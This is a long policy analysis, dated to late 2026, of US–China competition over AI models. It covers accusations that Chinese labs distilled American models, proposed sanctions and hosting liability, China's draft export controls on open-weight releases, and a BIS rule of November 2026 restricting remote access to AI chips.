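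The agencies list many models and skills, but they mostly do not say how much data each company took or how much that data improved its models. The dates in their account of DeepSeek also cannot all be right. They say the company distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can run without an account.

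In July, the Commerce Department raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed standard among developers worldwide, and the three American agencies call it legitimate and useful. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. The American officials in Chengdu warned that some of the collection of this output could amount to theft. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but AsiaOne notes that they do not instruct companies to distil American models.

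### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have come so close to the frontier. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some test results fit the American view. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored two points below GPT-5.5, the model from which Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens. Chinese models also come closest to American ones at coding, and the agencies say Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax extracted software engineering capabilities, among other skills. But a laboratory that simply concentrated on coding would show the same pattern.

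However, the alleged distillation would have supplied little data compared with a full training run. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegation produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. The trillion-weight model in BIS's threshold calculation would be trained on 17 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many. Training it on the extra data would take 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3.2 × 10^10), or about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, which is 0.2 percent of the original 10^26. That is far below the ten percent of training at which the Diffusion Rule would have started counting the teacher's operations. Good answers from a strong model improve another model much more than the same quantity of ordinary text, so the effect on ability could be far larger than 0.2 percent, but they do not replace the rest of the training.

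The dates also make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly by distilling Fable. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on public sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and developers usually need months to train a model that large. Fable's answers could have improved the final stage of training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Kratsios's claim about the servers in Thailand suggests another cause, since Moonshot would have had less need for restricted chips if American models' answers had been enough.

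Training the same model with and without the distilled data would test the effect of distillation directly. Moonshot published such a comparison for material on cyberattacks when it released K3.1 Pro, but it has not published one for the outputs of American models, and outsiders do not have the data. On the available evidence, distillation probably shortened the lag and made it cheaper for Chinese developers to stay close, but it is unlikely to explain most of their progress.

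If that is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag somewhat, but not to its earlier length. The agencies recommended that American companies detect suspicious use, share information about it and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but they would also mislead any honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation. The next few Chinese releases may show whether such defences matter, because if the defences work, the developers will have had less help from American models.

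### Whom the proposed restrictions would bind

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the accusations against Moonshot by saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said sanctions and export restrictions were "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. Officials also discussed measures aimed at American users and hosts.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Whom it would leave free |
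|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Suppliers of items subject to the EAR | People who download or host the company's published models |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans who pay the company or sign contracts with it | Most users abroad |
| Liability for hosting | US cloud companies and download sites | Hosts abroad, and people with their own copy |
| Purchasing bans | Government bodies and their contractors | Other companies, and foreign governments |
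| Public disclosure | US companies that use Chinese models | Everyone abroad |

BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

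Stout points out that a listing restricts exports to a company and does not stop Americans from downloading what the company has published. Some press accounts nonetheless describe a listing as a way to block American access to a company's models. BIS added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. A listing has no effect on models already in circulation, but it can make it harder for a laboratory to buy equipment and software for its next model.

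Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a company at all. How much this would affect an open-weight model depends partly on its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). If Moonshot were sanctioned, an American host could not lawfully sign that agreement without the Treasury's permission. GLM-5.3 Flash is under the MIT licence, so a host needs no contract with Z.ai and would probably be freer to keep hosting the model if Z.ai were sanctioned.

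Restricting the free model file itself would be harder because the sanctions statute exempts informational materials. Courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects the same obstacle for a ban on downloading a model, which would also face free-speech objections.

Sharma also describes reports of a possible executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Of the proposals, this one would probably have the largest effect inside the United States. Download sites such as Hugging Face and hosting companies such as Fireworks would have to drop the models or accept the legal risk. Their customers would have to switch models, find a host abroad or run the models themselves.

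Liability for hosting would do very little to keep a capable model from a country in a low access tier, and could reduce American oversight of how people there use it. A ministry in Jakarta that already ran K3.1 Pro on its own servers would be unaffected, and a company there without a copy could download one from a site outside the United States. A company that had been renting the model from Fireworks, an American host, could move to a foreign host, and the United States would lose the legal reach it had over Fireworks.

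A ban might still be worth having for other reasons. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues, against a common objection, that a ban would stop more than just law-abiding Americans, because many people with bad intentions also depend on Hugging Face or a large American cloud company, which US law can reach. MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment, wherever they came from, and accepts that the ban could not reach hosts and users abroad without international cooperation. That seems a reasonable way to reduce casual misuse in the United States, but it would not keep an ability from particular users abroad, which is the purpose of access tiers.

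The United States has put diplomatic pressure on a foreign user of a Chinese model at least once. Sharma writes that in 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. That was a large, publicly announced project using Chinese hardware. Washington would have much less to object to, or even to notice, if a ministry quietly downloaded a model and ran it on Nvidia chips.

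### Arguments over investment and the industry letter

Officials and some developers also worry about who will pay for the next frontier model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. If rivals can train their own models on an expensive model's answers and release those models for free, the original developer has less time to earn back its costs. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that a sponsor of a distillation bill in Congress similarly said staying ahead is incredibly expensive for American companies.

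Stout replies that customers will keep paying for a frontier model if it does things free models cannot, and that if they stop, the extra ability was not worth the price. This answers a complaint about ordinary competition better than one about distillation, because a developer that trains on a rival's answers avoids some of the rival's costs. Stout's better argument is that American providers can act against distillation sooner than regulators, because they see the accounts, payments and patterns of use long before any regulator does. Restricting open models while providers tolerate weak security would protect those providers from the consequences of their own failures.

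On 24 July, two days after Bessent's warning, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter defending open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) rests mainly on economic arguments. The signatories write that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier prices for every task. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. They admit that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They respond that defenders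 need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses more easily in an open model than in a closed one.

The signatories also ask policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft. They write that unlawful extraction from closed models raises "legitimate concerns", but that the government should deal with it through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of broad restrictions on distillation. OpenAI signed even though the security agencies list its models among those that Chinese companies distilled.

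Many of the signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, Fireworks hosts the models, and DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi. This interest does not make their arguments wrong. Most of the arguments support American open models as much as Chinese ones, and the letter never mentions China. An official could accept nearly all of it and still want to restrict K3, provided that American developers offered an equally good open-weight model.

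The campaign appears to have had some effect. MacCarthy thinks that lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies helped persuade the administration to leave open models out of its voluntary review in August. MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models as such but considers that exemption a mistake. An earlier article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), proposed mandatory safety testing for all models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) likewise rejects both a ban and a policy of ignoring the security risks.

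### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

Every binding restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and other limits cover federal contracts. These rules bind officials and contractors, but other private American companies may still use the models. Practice within the government has also been uneven. In September 2026 Reuters found that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

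The administration had not sanctioned any Chinese laboratory or placed one on the Entity List over distillation, and it had not issued the order on hosting. The September advisory carries no legal penalties, and American companies can decide whether to follow its recommendations.

In November officials were considering a milder measure. The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 18 November. The requirement would cover Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb said it mostly uses American models and runs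 the few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers. China's embassy said Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology.

Two House committee chairmen had meanwhile opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, a coding company that had built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure plan and said that some risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own machines.

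Congress was considering several bills but had not passed a law against distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and calling for Entity List action against the laboratories involved. The bipartisan bill that Johnson reported in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, write guidance on countering distillation. Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That bill could influence users in other countries if American developers published competitive models, since a company in São Paulo, for example, would then have an American alternative.

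## Beijing's plans to limit the release of Chinese models abroad

The Chinese government could stop an Indonesian ministry from downloading the next Kimi or GLM model by preventing its publication, whereas none of the American proposals would stop the download. In mid-2026 Beijing began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's strongest models. In October it published draft export controls that would require a licence for each new open-weight release of those models, but it promised to grant the licences automatically.

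### From private meetings to a public draft

On 7 July, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered both open and closed models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence.

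Some accounts added that Beijing planned to sort models into three tiers. Park, writing for the trade site Forkast, listed the tiers among the proposed measures. But *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces them to Chen Bing of Nankai University, who proposed them in May at a roundtable held by a division of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's scheme, developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* also calls the scheme an unofficial proposal. As of July, the reported meetings were unconfirmed.

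In an article published by the Jamestown Foundation in August, Cheung and Wang nevertheless concluded that Beijing was moving towards "tiered governance". Several prominent legal scholars supported the idea, and by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining it to a general audience.

In the first official text, released on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. China would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

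Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026) reports that the restricted technologies would include models with more than 2 trillion parameters. That includes Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 but not the much smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The CCTV account, in Wallstreetcn's *What the "Chinese AI ban" is about*, mentions two more thresholds: 10^26 training operations (the number BIS used in its Diffusion Rule) and ability that ranks in the world's top ten. It is unclear whether a model would have to meet one threshold or all of them, or who would rank the models.

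The controls depend heavily on how a model leaves China. A ministry spokesperson set out the main cases, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *The Commerce Ministry explains the catalogue revision*.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
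| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |
| App, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |

The ministry described this treatment as "graded and classified", according to Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers questions on the catalogue revision* (2026). Officials had therefore adopted the scholars' terms but proposed to treat open releases much more leniently than Chen had.

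The draft would still give Beijing a power that Washington lacks, because publishing a restricted model for the first time would count as an export that needs a licence. Under US rules, publication takes a model's weights outside US jurisdiction. The Chinese ministry says it would approve licences almost immediately, but it would learn of a release before the weights were public, and it could later delay releases by ending automatic approval.

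Cybersecurity may be the bigger obstacle. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do both. If the ministry classed such a model as prohibited, the promised automatic licence would probably not apply. GLM-5.3 would be exempt because it was already available for download when the draft came out (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), but its successor might not be.

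### The position in December 2026

A temporary registration requirement took effect with the draft and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before an export, a company must give the ministry details of the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and its expected value. The ministry evidently accepts this form for open releases, although it is better suited to a contract with one customer than to a file that anybody can download. According to the CCTV account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. In early November, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion limit.

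The public consultation closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries had finalised the catalogue by early December, so the draft remains the best guide to their intentions. Two lawyers who took part in the earlier discussions told the CCTV account that they were waiting for clearer instructions on how to apply the catalogue.

### Why China backed open weights

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had five percent of US computing power, which left it two years behind. Testers measured a lag of four to seven months, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate, but the shortage itself is real. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for the shortage because developers around the world improve the models. It also saves Beijing from supplying the computing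 for foreign users. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the countries using open-weight models pay for it instead.

Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can then adapt their products directly to that model. Liang said four Huawei chips were needed to match one from Nvidia, so these companies have a lot to gain from software written for their hardware. If foreign users then run Chinese models on Chinese chips, American chip controls become less effective.

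Another motive is influence over technical standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt a free model will "naturally accept" the standards and norms that come with it, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". The argument is plausible for tools and file formats, which users need to run a model, but weaker for political norms, because a user with the weights can retrain the model.

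Beijing has tied the policy to its diplomacy with developing countries. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help poorer countries get access to AI. Speaking at the same conference, President Xi Jinping urged delegates to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June had made this offer more attractive. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

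Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to release their models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but Z.ai's leaders changed their minds because of the fame DeepSeek gained by publishing R1. They also doubted that American customers would trust a Chinese hosted service. "People just don't accept your API", Li said.

### What now favours withholding

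Xi's July speech also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure. CNAS expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It also warns that nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, so officials deciding which models are safe to publish will sometimes be wrong. A dangerous model could not be recalled once published, and it could be used against Chinese targets as easily as foreign ones.

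An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which does, already has better models. This is a reasonable answer to fears about a rival state. It is less convincing about criminals, who would need only a few servers and, as Epoch's Firefox experiment showed, not much money. The ministry cited attacks by non-state groups as one of its reasons for the draft.

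Revenue is another reason to keep models closed. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max to sell it as a hosted service. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had questioned whether Chinese developers could build lasting businesses on open models, and warned that government support for them might not continue.

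Chinese developers also give more away by publishing their models as the models improve. American developers had little to learn from Chinese models that were far behind. Kimi K3 displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its launch, so by publishing the weights Moonshot let its rivals study a model that was ahead of theirs in at least one respect. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing also wants to decide who gets dangerous tools, as Washington did with Mythos.

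The companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft suggests they had some success, since it does not restrict hosted services and makes open releases easy. The lawyers said the ministries had revised several technical entries after companies raised concerns.

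### What dependent countries would lose

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published after the draft, treats it as a possible shift in China's long support for open-weight models and considers what that would mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it relies on. Many governments have sought this control by building on models that others published. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 50 language-model projects, 40 disclose how they build their models. Nineteen of those 40 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both.

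More than half of these projects would therefore lose something if developers stopped publishing good models. American and European companies publish weights too, so not all of these projects depend on China, but some clearly do. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

A government would keep the Chinese model it already had but miss later upgrades. A team that has adapted Qwen to its own language can do the same with a better Qwen model using fairly few chips. If Alibaba stopped publishing new Qwen models, the team would have to switch to another developer's model or train its own from scratch, which takes far more chips.

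Lawfare compares this dependence with Ethiopia's reliance on a Chinese-built telephone network. Ethiopia needed years, and a second supplier that was also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. A government can replace a model much faster than a phone network, but only if someone else has published a good enough alternative. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* also warns European governments that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another.

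### Two futures for a country in a low US tier

Suppose the best Chinese model is always six months behind the best American one, which is roughly the measured lag, and the United States permanently denies the American model to a particular country. If Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, the country gets its own copy of an equivalent model about six months later, so the US restriction delays each new ability by half a year.

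Now suppose Beijing makes developers wait a year before publishing each new model. When the policy starts, the country has the best Chinese model available, which is six months behind the American frontier. It gets no better model for the next twelve months while American developers continue to improve theirs, so by the end of that year it is 18 months behind. Chinese developers then start publishing year-old models, and the gap stays at 18 months.

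Copies already downloaded would slow the effect of such a policy, because neither Beijing nor Washington can delete them and the October draft would not control them. Users can also fine-tune an old model or give it better tools, which would close part of the gap with newer models but would not supply everything that a new generation learns in training.

While it waits for a private copy, the country might still use the newest Chinese models through a hosted service. The October draft would not prevent this, but the talks reported in July also covered closed models.

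| Chinese policy | Wait for an equivalent by any route | Wait for a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its best models | 6 months | 6 months |
| Publishes after a year, but sells hosted use | 6 months | 18 months |
| Publishes after a year and blocks hosted use | 18 months | 18 months |

If China sold only hosted access to its models, a US restriction would still delay a country's access to a given capability by only six months. But the country would have to send its data to a Chinese provider, which could refuse or end the service as Anthropic did in June. A hospital that wanted to run a near-frontier model on its own machines would have to wait a year longer than it does now. American companies could compete more easily for such customers, because Chinese models would no longer offer the independence that made them attractive.

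Limits on Chinese releases would also strengthen the security argument for US restrictions. Partners with early access to a model like Mythos would have up to 18 months to fix software before anyone could download an equivalent, though some attackers might get access sooner through a monitored Chinese service. Defenders in the restricted country would have to wait longer too.

Washington could not rely on this advantage, because Beijing could end it by allowing the release of one strong model, and other publishers could shorten it. For example, if an American company published models nine months behind the frontier, the wait for a private copy would fall from 18 months to nine. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid leaving the field to China. That policy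 would reduce dependence on Beijing, but it would also weaken American restrictions on access.

Beijing might also treat some countries better than others. The CCTV account contrasts the draft with American rules that sort countries into groups, but the ministry promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A country that the US places in a low tier could therefore get favorable treatment from China.

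For now, Beijing seems more likely to let developers keep releasing models abroad than to stop them. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all published models after the draft came out, and withholding them would undermine the offer Xi made to developing countries in July. The most likely exception is hacking ability. Moonshot had already removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, and the ministry could require other developers to do the same while still letting them publish models that excel at other tasks.

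## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

The United States can make it harder for a Chinese developer to get the chips to train its next model, though it cannot recall a model that is already public. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for AI chips that data centres abroad will use to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. It also requires a licence for chips going to five more countries. The rule does not control model weights, and it removed ECCN 4E091, the classification that had controlled them.

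In line with Executive Order 14434, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", the term used in earlier rules. The new term doesn't change what BIS controls. An "SI semiconductor" is what BIS used to call an advanced AI chip.

### Buying chips and renting them

Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau has needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips in any country. BIS reminded exporters of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But such a company could still rent chips that someone else owned. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through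 the cloud was not subject to the EAR.

Until November, data centres in Southeast Asia could therefore legally rent Nvidia chips to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). One operator, Singapore-based Megaspeed, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. Authorities in Singapore and the United States were investigating it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

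BIS released the rule a few days later but had been planning it for much longer. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) had reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

### How the licence requirement works

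BIS attached the new licence requirement to the chips themselves, which were already subject to the EAR, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company from Country Group D:5 or Macau. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen. Because the requirement applies to the chips, the rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic, which depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export.

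The requirement applies to data centres in London or Toronto as much as in Kuala Lumpur, and it covers servers that contain the chips as well as related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual allowance for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply.

If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator also needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that provided such services before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

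BIS will review applications case by case and may still approve large amounts of computing power for Chinese customers. The rule also doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, do not need a licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception means that companies such as TikTok do not need permission for an important part of their ordinary business. It may be hard to enforce, though, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

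### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800.

At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about ten and a half years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold of the old control on weights. Training with 8-bit values can roughly double the speed, but it would still take more than five years. Finishing in three months at 16 bits would require about 32,000 chips.

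Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Eight H100s can hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, and their combined TPP is about 126,000, or 1 percent of the threshold. The table compares several uses with the threshold. Its figures for serving the public are the rough estimates given earlier for a model that uses 50 billion weights per token.

| Use | H100 chips | Share of the threshold |
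|---|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion-weight model | 8 | 1% |
| One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | 3% |
| Ordinary use by five million people | 870 | 115% |
| AI agents for the same five million people | 17,000 | 22 times |
| Training with 10^26 operations in three months | 32,000 | 42 times |

BIS writes that the rule prevents the use of computing power at a level sufficient for "training or running of advanced SI models". This is true of training, but a company below the threshold could rent enough chips to run about 30 copies of K3.1 Pro. TPP also doesn't measure memory, which largely determines how many chips a copy needs. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so K3.1 Pro fits on 16 of them.

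Country Group D:5 also contains much smaller economies than China. In January 2025 the group included Iraq, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A hospital in Harare could run an open-weight model on a single server rented in South Africa, which would be about a hundredth of the threshold. The November rule would not block that rental, although sanctions might block particular customers.

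A laboratory could also adapt a published model while staying below the threshold. At the speed above, 760 H100s would take about a week to train a trillion-weight model on all the exchanges that Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of collecting. The rule therefore does little to stop a laboratory from distilling an American model's answers into an existing open-weight model.

### Linked data centres

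BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large cluster between several buildings. Linked data centers are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, however far apart they are.

This works well against training. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, and data centres connected closely enough to do so would probably count as linked. But separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from one operator in Malaysia and another 700 from an unconnected operator in Brazil, run the same model in both places, and apparently stay below the threshold at each.

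The rule is less clear about how an operator should count several small customers. BIS describes the test as access for "an entity", which suggests ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 chips each would not trigger it. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies", which could mean the operator must add their use together. The firm advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of counting. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so either could still change.

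### What the rule can slow

Large Chinese developers are the most likely to exceed the threshold, and they are already short of computing power. If they can no longer rent large clusters abroad, they will have to train with fewer chips, take longer, or find more chips at home. Some may find more at home, because in January BIS (2026) began considering licences for chips such as the H200 case by case for buyers in China, instead of refusing them by default.

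*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, estimates that the AI computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be six times the total available to Chinese companies. It would be twelve times that total if Washington robustly enforced its rules on remote access and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences. The November rule alone would produce only part of that increase.

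If total American computing power were the same, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power with a twelvefold gap as with a sixfold one. A laboratory with half as many chips takes twice as long to complete the same training run, or uses half as many operations to train its model. That would probably delay the next Kimi or GLM model, but it would not double the capability lag, because better training methods and data can make up for some of the missing chips.

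The rule supports American access restrictions mainly by slowing Chinese training. This delays open models that match closed ones, so restrictions on the closed models stay effective for longer. The rule cannot delay access to abilities that Chinese developers have already published.

The rule also affects hosted Chinese services differently from open weights. If Moonshot rented 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to sell hosted access to K3.1 Pro, the data centre would need a licence. If a Malaysian company used the same chips to serve the published model to its own customers, this part of the rule would probably not apply, because the chips would not be serving a Chinese company. The rule gives Chinese developers slightly more reason to publish weights, because it makes it harder to reach customers abroad through hosting.

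American opinion is divided over whether the benefits of tighter chip controls outweigh the drawbacks. Rhodium Group describes a debate over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic and others argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power before that process speeds up, and that it can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. Huang and his allies expect tighter controls to push China towards self-reliance and deprive the United States of the influence it gains from Chinese dependence on its chips.

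Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 partly support both sides. With strict controls, the American advantage would be seventeenfold if China struggled to expand its own chip production, but only fivefold if it succeeded. The controls therefore look more reliable over the next two years than over the following three, and Chinese factories could eventually undo most of their effect. Rhodium Group still considers it necessary under either policy to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental, because a government would have to control access to chips before it could trade that access for concessions.

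### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this licence, provided the exporter reports the transactions. The separate requirement for chips used to serve large Chinese customers still applies.

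BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence, and that a large data-centre or electronics industry does not prove that a government tolerates diversion. The Megaspeed case gives some support for including Singapore, where the company is based, and Malaysia, where it was building a large data centre in October, but the public case for including Brazil is much weaker.

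Singapore's government rejected any suggestion that it tolerates evasion and called the country a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its Ministry of Home Affairs has also complained that American investigators did little to help with its own inquiries into chip exports, despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

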